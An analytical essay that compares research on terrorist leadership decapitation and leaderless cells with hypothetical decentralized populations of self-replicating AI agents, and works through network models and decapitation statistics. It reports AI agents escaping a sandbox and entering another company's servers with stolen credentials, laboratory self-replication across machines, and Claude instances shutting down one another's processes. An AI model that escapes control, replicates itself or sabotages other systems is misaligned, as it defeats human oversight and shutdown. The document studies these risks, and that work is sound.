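# Leadership Decapitation and Leaderless Cells as Analogies for AI Populations Without a Center

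## The comparison between leaderless groups and uncontrolled AI copies

Leadership decapitation means killing or capturing a group's top leader or leaders. Governments use it against terrorist, insurgent and criminal organizations, and political scientists have compiled data on what happens to those groups afterwards. Proponents of a doctrine called leaderless resistance recommend forming groups that have no leader for a government to remove. People who study artificial intelligence have begun to describe a similar problem, in which many copies of an AI system run on computers outside anyone's control and no copy directs the others. A government might not be able to stop them by removing any single machine or person.

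The research on violent groups is somewhat relevant to that problem, though all of it concerns people. How relevant it is depends on which features of a leaderless group a population of AI copies would share.

### Terms from the study of violent groups

Many clandestine groups divide themselves into cells, small units that know little about one another. This limits the damage from an arrest, since a captured member can give away only the few people they have met. A group made of cells may still have a leader, and usually someone above the cells supplies money and instructions and decides when to act.

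Leaderless resistance removes that upper layer. Cells or individuals act for a shared cause without orders from a command or contact with one. They share a set of beliefs and may have read the same material.

A center is any person, machine or resource that the other members of a group depend on and cannot quickly replace. An obscure bookkeeper may well be a center if nobody else knows where the money is. Succession is the replacement of a lost leader by another member. A leader with a capable deputy may not be a center, because succession can happen quickly.

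### Terms from AI

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called its weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. By itself, a model only turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it carry out multi-step tasks on its own. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe an agent as working in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. They warn that by "plans" they mean only that the agent's outputs would count as planning if a person had produced them, and that the word doesn't imply human-like understanding or intent. This warning applies even more to a word like "insurgent".

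A copy is one running instance of an AI agent. Copies of the same agent have the same weights, but each has its own memory and may be working on a different task with different information. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the application code and the software environment they run in. A headless AI population is many copies of an AI agent running outside human control, with no copy directing the others.

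No one has yet reported such a population. According to Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026), AI agents had already broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but full escape was still hypothetical. The best-known case happened in July 2026. OpenAI's models got out of a "sandbox", a closed testing environment, and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, said in the same article that the agents had done what their training taught them to do and that the sandbox security was lax. If he is right, the episode is poor evidence that AI systems have aims of their own, but it is still relevant here because a copy can be hard to stop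 whether or not its goal came from a person.

### Command servers and agents that set their own tasks

A botnet is a network of computers that someone has infected with malicious software and controls remotely. In the simplest design, every infected computer does little until it receives instructions from one command server, which is a center in the sense above. If the police seize that server, the operator loses all the infected computers at once, and the network is disabled even though the malicious software is still on every machine. An AI agent might not have this weakness, because it can generate its own next step from a broad goal that someone gave it at the start. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, reports on researchers who showed how malware could use AI to make decisions that human hackers traditionally make. Cutting such an agent off from its operator removes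 a source of new instructions that it may not need. However, an agent that sets its own tasks but runs on a company's servers still stops when the company switches it off.

### The argument in numbered form

The comparison can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Removing a leader works by taking away something that only the leader supplied.
2. A group with no leader offers no such target.
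3. Each AI copy carries everything it needs to continue.
4. So no single removal would stop a headless AI population.

A counter-argument starts from the same groups and draws a more reassuring lesson.

5. Groups without a leader are weaker than groups with one, and AI copies without a leader would be weaker too.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about people, and it allows that decapitation can fail. If a successor takes over quickly, the group still has someone doing the leader's job. Premise 2 is narrower than it first appears, because a group with no leader may still have another kind of center, such as a single donor or a single website through which sympathizers find one another. Together, the premises establish only that a government cannot defeat a leaderless group by removing its leader, and they leave open whether it could defeat the group by removing something else.

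The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If every copy carries everything it needs, premise 4 follows almost directly, without any evidence from insurgencies. The evidence for premise 3 is recent and comes from laboratories. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable practice server and install a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 16 of the 48 attempts in which it did not refuse the task. In a separate trial, the researchers started one agent on a machine in Canada with one written instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy copied itself to one in Finland, and the next to one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. Each copy ran its own weights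 locally and received the original instruction from the copy before it. Passing on the instruction this way fits the contrast with botnets, because no copy had to call back to another machine for orders.

The same experiments show where premise 3 fails. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy in 81% of the attempts it did not refuse, the best result of any model tested, but the copy was of a Qwen model. Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and the agent had no access to its own weights. Premise 3 is false of any agent in that position. It also seems to be false of the agents discussed in *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. The essay points out that small text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, define agents such as OpenClaw. These files are far easier to copy than weights, but an agent that copied only them would still need somebody to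 run a model for it.

The other difficulty is the size of the models. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quoted cybersecurity experts who doubted that the experiment represented an immediate threat, because today's large models take up hundreds of gigabytes and moving them around a monitored company network would probably attract notice. One of them considered self-replication by a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos infeasible for now, given the resources it would require. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, tested whether smaller models could run on cheap household electronics such as television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) got itself or a similar model running on eight of nine hardware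 types. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to string the steps together. They expected small models to become capable enough to replicate by the end of 2026, though the models might spread slowly, doubling over days.

These two results have opposing effects on the argument as a whole. Small models could most easily carry everything they need, but they are generally less capable. So, at least until small models improve, Premise 3 is most plausible for the copies that would worry a government least.

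Several authors assert conclusion 4 without drawing on violent groups. Air and colleagues write that an agent that spreads by itself "cannot be contained at a single point" and that defenders would have to disable every copy. Zhou and Freeman say their replicator would be hard to stop because it has no central shut-off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a much stronger claim, that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably and that humans might then lose control for good. This claim does not follow from the premises. Even if no single removal is enough, many removals might be, and police do sometimes break up a leaderless group by arresting its members one after another. Conclusion 4 also does not rule out a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables many units at once because they share a weakness. Copies with identical weights and software have more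 in common than the members of any human group, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them.

The counter-argument in premise 5 combines a claim about people, which can be checked against plenty of history, with a prediction about AI, for which there is little evidence. In August 2026 SecurityWeek reported on an Anthropic experiment in which researchers ran three instances of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and told each to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Over four hours, every instance concluded that the others were deliberately obstructing it, and they disabled one another's accounts and shut down one another's processes. Identical weights therefore did not produce cooperation when the tasks conflicted and there was no coordinator. However, the researchers had designed the tasks to conflict,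 and copies that all had the same goal could behave differently.

Conclusions 4 and 5 are compatible. A leaderless AI population might be impossible to stop with a single action and also too disorganized to do much. One conclusion is about how long the population lasts, and the other is about how much harm it does in that time. Studies of violent groups also measure these separately.

### Who draws the comparison in print

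Few authors, if any, argue outright that we can learn something about AI copies from decapitation research or leaderless resistance. The closest a title comes is "Robot Insurgency", the research organization RAND's name for a 2025 crisis exercise about rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential*, the report on the exercise by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), uses the name without arguing for the comparison. Participants in the exercise wanted different responses depending on whether terrorists or a rogue AI had carried out the attack.

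Writers tend to use examples from computing to convey that nobody could switch off a spreading AI. Zhou and Freeman use the worm, a program that copies itself between computers without human input. ABC News recounts that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned of a botnet. The forum post *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who challenges doubters to turn off a computer virus or the Bitcoin network. Another forum post, *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, compares an imagined conflict between people and a rogue model to a lopsided game of chess.

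Computer worms and Bitcoin are good comparisons for the narrow question of how to shut something down. A worm copies itself, which no insurgent can do, and Bitcoin runs without a central operator. But worms do not disagree with each other about what to do next, and no one has ever had to negotiate with one. If AI agents make choices in roughly the way the warnings suppose, some of what matters about them has no counterpart in older software, and human groups are the more natural comparison for it. That is the main reason to take the comparison with violent groups seriously, even though little has been written on it.

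Work on defense also gives a reason to be cautious about this comparison. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a rogue AI as a potential new class of threat actor and treats traditional defense planning's focus on human adversaries, both state and non-state, as a blind spot. Treating AI copies as another insurgency could make that blind spot worse.

### What an analogy can supply

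The analogy can suggest which variables matter. Research on violent groups points to what members get from a leader, how long a replacement takes to become effective, and whether anyone can commit the rest to an agreement. An investigator could ask a version of each question about a population of AI copies, but could easily overlook some of them by starting from computer worms.

Effect sizes from studies of human groups cannot be carried over to AI populations. Suppose a study found that groups that lost their leader ended at twice the rate of groups that did not. That figure would reflect how people respond to fear and grief, how long it takes to train a commander, and what governments were doing to those groups at the time. There is no reason to expect the same figure for software, where a replacement may take only hours. Carrying lessons over is risky even from one human conflict to another.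 Metz (2024), in *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency*, complains that states keep expecting future insurgencies to be versions of Mao Zedong's "people's war", which reflected the political and technological conditions of its own time. AI copies differ from a guerrilla army far more than one insurgency differs from another, and since no one has observed a leaderless AI population, there is no AI rate to check a borrowed number against.

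## What counts as the center of a network

The effect of removing a leader depends on what that leader supplied. A center can supply four separate things: orders, connection, material support and shared beliefs. The head of one clandestine group may supply them all by giving the orders, carrying messages between people who never meet, raising the money and writing the manifesto, while another group may divide these jobs among four people.

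Orders are decisions that other members carry out. Connection is a route for messages between members who do not know one another. Material supply covers money, weapons and training. Shared beliefs consist of the cause and ideas about which acts serve it. Members regularly need new orders, messages and money, but they keep the beliefs and training they have absorbed after the teacher is gone. A group that loses its only source of orders may therefore stall within days, while one that loses its ideologue may carry on for years.

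### An ideologue, a financier and a courier

Louis Beam, an American anti-government activist, popularized leaderless resistance among white nationalists. *Leaderless resistance today* (Garfinkel, 2003) argues that causes using it can withstand counterterrorism based on network analysis. An ideologue who only publishes supplies beliefs but commands nobody. He is a center only while his readers still need something from him. If the government arrests him after his essay has circulated, his readers still have the text. He remains a center if followers wait for him to rule on each new question, such as whether a certain kind of target is legitimate, because they cannot easily replace him and his rulings work much like orders.

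A financier may also command nobody, and may not even belong to the group. *Drug supply networks*, a systematic review of research on the illicit drug trade, includes a study by Morselli and Giguere of 110 people involved in importing hashish and cocaine into Canada, 82 of them traffickers. They found that people who handled money without trafficking were more important in the network than the traffickers. Another Canadian study in the review found that professional money launderers tended not to be members of organized crime groups, so a list of members by rank would leave most of them out.

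A financier is more central to a network when fewer others could fund it. Carley (2007), in *Dynamic Network Analysis in Counterterrorism Research*, recommends measuring who has exclusive access to a resource, since removing that person may disrupt a group more than removing the person with the most contacts. The same measure would suit AI copies that all depended on one source of computing power.

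A courier who carries all of a group's messages connects its members. He may be junior and may never read the messages, but as the group is currently organized, its members cannot communicate without him. He is a center only if they would struggle to find another route. Carley's *Dynamic Network Analysis* simulated groups that lost a go-between and found that the separated parts typically reconnected, because members looked for other contacts. That is easier for old friends than for two cells with no acquaintance in common. The compartments that protect a group from informers probably also make its couriers harder to replace.

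### Measuring a member's position

Most of the mathematics in this field is about how members are connected. A network is a set of nodes joined by links. Here each node is a member, and a link joins two members who communicate. A member's degree is its number of links. The distance between two members is the number of links on the shortest route between them.

Betweenness counts the pairs of other members whose shortest route runs through a given member. If a pair has several equally short routes, it counts as the fraction of those routes that run through the member. The courier above might have a low degree, with one contact in each of two cells, but a very high betweenness.

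Researchers often measure how intact a network is by the size of its largest connected component, which is the largest set of members who can all reach one another by some route. *Network disruption via continuous batch removal*, a study of the Sicilian Mafia, defines the disruption problem as finding the smallest set of members whose removal shrinks this component the most. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly for every large network. Analysts therefore commonly use a shortcut, ranking members by degree or betweenness and removing them from the top of the list.

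### Ten members in four arrangements

Suppose a group has ten members. In a star, one hub is linked to each of the other nine, who have no links among themselves. In a ring, each member is linked to two neighbors. In a complete graph, everyone is linked to everyone else. The group could also be ten cells of one person each, with no links between them.

| Arrangement | Links | Average distance | Others a captured member can expose | Largest connected component after the worst single removal |
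|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 9 | 1.8 | 9 for the hub, 1 for anyone else | 1 |
| Ring | 10 | About 2.8 | 2 | 9 |
| Complete graph | 45 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Isolated cells | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 1 |

The average distances are taken over all pairs of members, and ten people form 45 pairs. In the star, the nine pairs that include the hub are one step apart and the other 36 are two steps apart, so the average is (9 × 1 + 36 × 2) / 45, or 1.8. In the ring, each member has two others at each distance from 1 to 4 and one at distance 5. These nine distances add up to 25, so the average is about 2.8. Isolated cells have no routes between them, so there are no distances to average.

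The star's hub has a betweenness of 36, because every pair of other members communicates through it, and everyone else in the star has zero. Each member of the ring has a betweenness of 8. Everyone in the complete graph has zero, because every pair is directly connected.

Removing the hub of the star leaves nine people with no contact with one another. Removing anyone from the ring leaves a connected chain of nine, but the average distance rises to 3.3. Removing the person in the middle of that chain then splits it into two chains of four. The complete graph stays complete however many members the police remove, but a single captured member can name all the others.

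The star does better against police who know nothing about its structure. If they arrest one of the ten members at random, they have only a one in ten chance of catching the hub, and the person they catch can expose 1.8 others on average, compared with 2 in the ring and 9 in the complete graph. So how vulnerable the star is depends mostly on how much the police know.

The table also shows that these measures cannot distinguish a star that has just lost its hub from a set of isolated cells that never had one. Both have a largest connected component of one, but they differ in whether members can act alone, which cannot be read from the links. The same problem affects a common index of centralization, which adds up how far each member's degree falls short of the highest degree and divides by the largest possible total. For ten members that total is 72, and the star scores 72/72, or 1. The ring,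 the complete graph and the isolated cells all score zero. A finding about networks that are "decentralized" on this index could therefore describe a group in which everyone talks to everyone or one in which nobody talks.

Links also do not show who commands whom. Farley (2003), in *Breaking Al Qaeda Cells*, objects that graphs of terrorist cells leave out hierarchy. Police might cut a network into two parts that cannot communicate and still leave one part with a leader and enough followers to carry out a devastating attack.

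### Random failures and the removal of hubs

The best-known result on removing hubs comes from a physics paper, *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) generated two kinds of network on a computer, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one kind, they placed links at random, so most nodes had a similar number. In the other, called scale-free, each new node was more likely to attach to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few hubs and a large majority of nodes with only one or two links.

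They then removed nodes and measured the average distance between those that remained. Losing 5% of nodes at random made no difference to the scale-free network, since nearly all the lost nodes had few links. Losing the 5% with the most links doubled the average distance, and the network fell apart once about 18% of all nodes had been removed in this way. In the random network, the choice of nodes made little difference, and the network fell apart at about 28% either way. A map of the real internet with 6,209 nodes gave a similar result. Removing 2.5% at random had no effect on the average distance, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it.

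This is the star example on a large scale, and it is good evidence about networks that have hubs, cannot replace lost links and face an attacker who knows where the hubs are. Criminal groups do not always meet those conditions. Between 2014 and 2016, the Brazilian Federal Police raided a dark-web forum whose users shared child sexual abuse material. Requião da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues (2020) mapped the forum from police data in *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation*. They found that only 7.4% of users shared relevant content, and that the police would have needed to target about 60% of this core to break its connections completely. The actual arrests had about the same effect on the network as removing users at random.

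Which members are best to remove also depends on how many can be removed. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, built a simulation from 16,847 drug exchanges among 7,295 users of a darknet market. Deleting the most structurally important users was effective when done on a large scale. When the attack reached only a small part of the network, deleting many weakly connected users deterred more transactions. A government that can remove only one leader is limited to a small-scale attack.

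### Secrecy against the flow of information

A group might choose its structure to survive arrests. Roy Lindelauf and colleagues modeled this choice in *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (2008) as a trade-off between secrecy and coordination. If every member is equally likely to be caught, the best network in their model is a complete graph when the authorities are unlikely to detect a link, and a star when they are likely to detect one.

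The model scores a network by multiplying a measure of information by a measure of secrecy, as *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) explains. A simple version works for the ten members above. Let information be one divided by the average distance. Let secrecy be the expected share of the group that stays unexposed after the police catch one member at random and find each of that member's links with probability p. The scores are then:

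- complete graph: 0.9 − 0.9p
- star: 0.5 − 0.1p
- ring: about 0.32 − 0.07p

The complete graph's score falls from 0.81 when the police find one link in ten to 0.09 when they find nine in ten, while the star's falls only from 0.49 to 0.41. The two graphs score the same when the police find half the links, and the ring never scores higher than the star.

The secretive group chooses the arrangement with the most obvious center because the police in this version catch people at random. When Lindelauf and colleagues made a member's risk of exposure depend on that member's position in the network, the best structures looked like cells. Their later paper, *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009), found that networks that balance secrecy against information also hold up well when the authorities target highly connected members. In *A game of hide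 and seek in networks* (2020), a leader designs the network and chooses where in it to hide. No network does better than a ring or a core-periphery network, which has a well-connected core and an outer set of members with few links.

In all these models, the group needs to communicate. Ten isolated cells have an information score of zero, so their overall score is zero however secret they are. The models therefore cannot test leaderless resistance, because its proponents deny that cells need to exchange messages. Whether the proponents are right depends on what cells can do with shared beliefs alone.

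### Networks that repair themselves

A drawing of a network shows it at one moment, but members who lose a contact can look for another. In Carley's earlier paper, the simulated members learned, forgot and chose whom to talk to, preferring people who resembled them or had expertise they needed. Carley removed members in three ways: at random, by number of links, and by "cognitive load", a measure of how many people, resources and tasks someone has to manage. The cellular networks, which had tightly knit cells of three to ten members, recovered whichever method Carley used. In one run, removing the person with the highest cognitive load caused several new leaders to emerge, each more directive than the old one. Tsvetovat and Carley (2005) explain in *Structural Knowledge and Success of Anti-Terrorist Activity* that such removals fail in the long run because people with nearly the same contacts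 as the lost member fill the gap.

By 2007 Carley was applying the model to networks based partly on public reports about real groups. One simulation removed the top leaders of al-Qaeda and Hamas. Carley said that Hamas's actual performance improved after it lost its leader, Ahmed Yassin. In a separate run on al-Qaeda's network as of 2000, every removal made the group perform worse, and removing everyone with a high cognitive load did more damage than removing Osama bin Laden alone. Carley warned that such results show which action would do more damage but do not predict how much. Performance in these models is also a narrow measure, such as how accurately the group would sort information in a simple test, and does not include the number of attacks.

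Criminologists have richer data. Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) combined four years of Dutch police intelligence with arrest records from the same region, according to Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016). The cannabis-growing part of the network had 793 people. Duijn and colleagues simulated five ways of removing people: at random, by degree, by betweenness, by the value of a person's skills, and by skills and degree together. The remaining members found replacements at random, by closeness in the network, or by number of contacts. None of the five strategies disrupted the network, and in some cases it became more efficient. The likely reason is that the original network was inefficient and had never needed to reorganize.

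However, Duijn and colleagues also found that repairs gradually made the network more visible, which would give investigators new chances to identify replacements. They concluded that disruption takes a long and consistent effort. Intervention worked better against recently established networks than against older ones.

Newer Dutch work also finds that networks recover, but it gives less reason for hope about visibility. In *The Paradox of Intervention*, Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025) used police intelligence from 2006 to 2023 to calibrate a model in which people weigh the gains from working together against the risk of detection. Arresting the people with the highest betweenness was among the most effective ways to reduce crime in the model. It lowered criminal activity and the number of links at first, but the effect faded. Some interventions left a network with fewer links and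 more crime, a result they call "criminal opacity amplification". The University of Amsterdam announced the study's publication in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that December in *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), which says that networks under pressure often reorganize into smaller, more specialized groups.

The two models' results may differ because the models have different rules for how people respond. Duijn and colleagues gave survivors rules for finding a replacement, and each search creates new links for the police to notice. Van Elteren and colleagues let people drop links that had become too risky. Their model also treats every link as equal and two-way, although they acknowledge that real leaders influence subordinates more than subordinates influence them. So the model is better evidence about the loss of a go-between than about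 the loss of a commander.

Another set of simulations, in *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017), compared removing people with high betweenness, the go-betweens, with removing people who held money or the chemicals needed to make drugs. Targeting betweenness disrupted the networks in the fewest steps. This may not mean that go-betweens are better targets than suppliers, because researchers in this field often measure disruption by how far a network breaks into pieces, which favors removing the people who hold it together. That measure can miss the effect of removing suppliers, which may leave a drug network with nothing to sell even if its members can all still talk to one another.

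Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, in which the researchers decide how survivors behave. Berlusconi (2021) instead used wiretapped conversations to follow a real drug network before and after the arrest of its key player. The remaining members put security ahead of efficiency and kept working together. Van Elteren and colleagues cite Operation Venetic, in which British, French and Dutch authorities made more than 800 arrests in 2020. Within months, the Dutch authorities reported massive drug seizures in Rotterdam. The seizures are consistent with a quick recovery, though the drugs could also have belonged to groups that the arrests never touched.

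Whether a static drawing of a network is good enough depends on how quickly the network repairs itself. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, a study of Brazilian police intelligence, describes the characteristic time a network takes to settle after an attack. If the police can make their next arrests within that time, they can treat the network as fixed, and the results on hubs apply. If they are slower, they face a different network each time. The study could not estimate the characteristic time because its data came from a single snapshot. How long a network takes to settle is the same question as whether its members can "quickly" replace a center, and the answer probably differs for each kind of supply. According to earlier comparisons summarized in *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption*, networks built on personal contact, such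 as the Mafia, break more easily than ideological ones but often recover faster.

### What the analyst cannot see

Police never have the full list of members. *Human and social capital strategies for Mafia network disruption* (2022) describes complete data as impossible to gather because the network keeps changing and has no clear boundary. In *Garbage in Garbage out*, Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025) tested how much this matters with data on four real networks: a London youth gang, the Calabrian mafia ('Ndrangheta), a New York cocaine ring and the group behind the Madrid train bombings. They hid some of the members, chose targets from the rest, and tracked how fast the largest connected component shrank, repeating the test 1,000 times for each method of choosing targets. Hiding even 20% of the members severely weakened the best methods. Wrong information about links did much less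 harm than missing members.

The less centralized networks were harder to break even with full data. Yeung and colleagues plotted the size of each network's largest connected component as the network lost members. They scored the network by the area under that curve, so a low score means a quick collapse. The cocaine ring scored 0.108 on average and the 'Ndrangheta 0.332. Yeung and colleagues concluded that police would need almost complete knowledge to dismantle networks like the gang and the 'Ndrangheta.

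Carley's earlier simulations gave more encouraging results. Removals worked less well when the analyst knew only 90%, 75% or 50% of the members, but any removal still reduced the group's performance more than doing nothing did. The two results are compatible, because a removal can make a group worse at its work without breaking it into pieces.

Missing data can also hide a center. Carley describes two teams that collected information on the insurgency in Iraq and refused to talk to each other. One recorded who took part in each incident and found many small, unconnected groups. The other recorded who attended meetings of the resistance and found a core that seemed to be in charge. When Carley's group combined the two datasets, the small groups were on the fringe of the core. The prevailing view at the time was that the insurgents were disconnected, but in newspaper reports from November 19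 to December 25, the same group of about 50 people appeared repeatedly, with strong ties to one another. An analyst with only the incident reports would have called the insurgency leaderless and might never have looked for its leaders.

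## Whether killing or arresting leaders weakens violent groups

Most of the network studies rely on simulations, but political scientists have counted what happened to real groups after governments killed or captured their leaders. The best-known counts seem to disagree. Jenna Jordan argued in *When Heads Roll* (2009) that decapitation is ineffective and may prolong a group's life. Two articles in the same 2012 issue of *International Security* disagreed with her. Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, found that terrorist groups ended at a much higher rate after losing a leader. Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?*, found that governments were more likely to defeat an insurgency in years when they removed its leader than in years when they tried and failed.

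| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan (2009) | 298 removals from 96 groups, 1945–2004 | The group is inactive for two years | Groups that kept their leaders | 17% of removals succeeded |
| Price | 207 groups, 1970–2008 | The group ends, however long that takes | Groups that had not lost a leader | 3.6 to 6.7 times the rate of ending |
| Johnston | 118 attempts in 90 campaigns, mostly 1975–2003 | The campaign ends, or the government wins, in the same year | Attempts that failed | Endings up 27 percentage points, victories up 32 |

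Some of the disagreement is about facts, but more of it is about what to count and what to compare it with.

### Collapse within two years

Jordan counted a leader's removal as a success only if the group was then inactive for two years. Rowlands and Kilberg (2011), in *Organizational Structure and the Effects of Targeting Terrorist Leadership*, trace this period to the standard of proof for the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, 17% of the removals succeeded by Jordan's measure.

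Price's data look better for governments. Of the 131 groups that lost a leader, 40 (about 30%) ended within two years. But Jordan counted removals and Price counted groups, and a group can lose many leaders while collapsing only once. Johnston lists five leader removals for Algeria's Armed Islamic Group between 1992 and 2002. Even if the group had collapsed the day after the fifth, counting removals would have produced at least two failures from the early 1990s, while counting groups would have produced one success.

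Price recorded 204 removals, so 40 collapses come to about 20% of them, or slightly more if some groups lost two leaders in their last two years. That is close to Jordan's 17%, although Jordan's cases, unlike Price's, include senior members below the top. Both datasets therefore support the finding that most groups outlast the loss of a leader by more than two years.

Whether 17% is a poor result depends on how often groups collapse anyway. In the data Rowlands and Kilberg used, which cover 249 groups with at least ten attempted attacks each, about 4.5% of groups ended in any given year. That would be about 9% over two years, which makes Jordan's 17% look like a modest success. The comparison is rough because the two datasets have different rules for including groups, but it shows that a low success rate is not by itself evidence of failure.

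Jordan compared organizations that lost a leader with organizations that did not. According to Wilson Quarterly (2010), 70% of the organizations that never lost a leader collapsed, a higher share than among those that lost one. Price's raw counts show the opposite pattern. By 2008, 93 of the 131 groups that lost a leader had ended (71%), compared with 44 of the 76 that had not lost one (58%).

Neither comparison is reliable, because a group that lasts longer has more chances to lose a leader. Police have thirty years to catch the leader of a group that lasts thirty years, but only one year if the group dissolves after one. Decapitated groups would tend to be long-lived even if decapitation had no effect, so a simple comparison would make losing a leader appear to help a group survive. This bias may explain part of Jordan's result. It may be weaker in Price's counts, which leave out many of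 the shortest-lived groups by generally requiring at least four attacks, one of them fatal.

### The rate at which groups end

A better method is to compare groups of the same age. Suppose 5 of every 100 groups that still have their leader end in a given year, and 20 of every 100 groups that have lost their leader do. The hazard ratio is then about 4, meaning that groups without their leader end at about four times the rate of groups with one.

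If the two rates stayed the same for ten years, about 40 of the first hundred groups and about 89 of the second hundred would have ended, which is a little over twice as many, not four times. A large hazard ratio can therefore go with a fairly small difference in how many groups eventually end, as in Price's 71% and 58%.

Price estimated hazard ratios with a Cox model, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive. Whenever a group ends, the model compares it with all the groups that had lasted at least as long. A group counts as intact until the year it loses its leader and as decapitated afterwards, so its early years no longer count for or against decapitation. The model also uses groups that were still active in 2008, since they lasted at least until then. Price also adjusted for other possible influences, including the group's size, ideology, allies and rivals, and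 the wealth and political system of the country it was fighting.

The range of 3.6 to 6.7 comes from three assumptions about how long losing a leader damages a group: for the rest of the group's life, for two years, or only for the year of the loss. Groups that lost a leader ended at a higher rate under all three assumptions.

Price then looked at leaders who left in other ways. When the effect was limited to the year of the change, the hazard ratio was about 7.2 for decapitation, 5.8 when the group expelled its leader and 4.7 when the leader resigned, and these figures are statistically indistinguishable. The harm does not seem to depend on a government removing the leader, which fits the first premise of the argument about leaderless groups, that removal works by taking away something the leader supplied. This support is weaker than it looks, though, since leaders often quit or lose a power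 struggle because the group is already failing. Price's list of other leadership changes also includes leaders who accepted a cease-fire and went into politics, which is nearly the same as the group ending.

### How the effect shrinks with time

Cox models ordinarily assume that a hazard ratio stays constant. Price's data violated this assumption, so a further model let the effect of decapitation change from year to year:

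hazard ratio = exp(2.17 − 0.073t)

Here exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets, and t is time in years.

| t | Exponent | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.17 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| 30 | −0.02 | 1.0 |

The ratio falls by about 7% a year and halves roughly every nine and a half years. At twenty years the formula gives a ratio of 2.0, so decapitation would still double the rate. The ratio reaches 1, meaning no effect, only after 2.17 / 0.073 years, or just under thirty. Price nevertheless concludes that decapitation may have no effect after about twenty years, and a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center repeats this.

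The twenty-year claim could still be right in a weaker sense, if the estimate at that point is so uncertain that its margin of error includes 1. For a conventional 95% interval, that requires a standard error of at least 0.36 on the exponent of 0.71. A standard error that large would not be surprising, since Price estimates that the average group lasts about 16 years and relatively few are left to observe at twenty. In that case, however, the data on old groups would only fail to rule out zero effect, and the best single guess would still be that losing a leader doubles the rate.

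The meaning of t is also unclear. In the main text it is the group's age, but a footnote to the formula refers to the years after decapitation. Price advises governments to remove leaders as early as possible in a group's life. The formula supports this advice only if t is the group's age, because older groups are then harder to damage. If t is the time since decapitation, the damage wears off, and removing the leader of an old group could do as much damage as removing the leader of a new one.

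Jordan's study also found that older groups were more resilient. Johnston found the reverse. Government victory was 46 percentage points more likely after a successful removal in campaigns that had lasted over ten years, and 28 points more likely in younger ones. But there were only 27 observations from the older campaigns, and the difference between the two estimates is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

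### Leaders who fall because their group is losing

In 2009 the Sri Lankan army killed Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of the Tamil Tigers, in the last days of a war it had nearly won. The Tigers' forces collapsed at the same time. A dataset that records only the year would show a decapitation followed at once by a defeat, although the defeat did more to cause his death than his death did to cause the defeat.

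Studies of leadership decapitation face a selection problem. Governments do not remove leaders at random moments, so the groups that lose a leader differ from those that do not, and that difference may explain what happens to them afterward. The bias can run in either direction. A government that is overrunning a group's territory will catch more leaders, which makes decapitation look more effective than it is. But a government may also target leaders because a group is growing and dangerous, as Johnston suggests the United States did in Pakistan, and then decapitation will look useless or harmful.

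To check for selection bias, Price looked at groups whose leaders died of illness or in accidents. These groups ended at 2.5 times the normal rate, and since no government chose when the leaders died, Price takes this as a sign that the main result is not an artifact of selection. The test is clever, but it rests on fewer than twenty deaths, none of the groups ended in the year its leader died, and the result is significant only at the 10% level. Deaths from illness are also not entirely random, because older leaders tend to run older groups. Taken at face value, the 2.5 is also lower than any of the main estimates for decapitation, so some of the larger effect could come from governments catching leaders of groups that were already in trouble.

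Johnston compared successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones. Governments choose when to make an attempt, but its success often depends on luck. The Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev reportedly escaped one plot because a late change to his travel plans put him in a different car. If luck decides the outcome, campaigns in which the leader narrowly survived are a good guide to what would have happened in the other campaigns if their leaders had not been removed.

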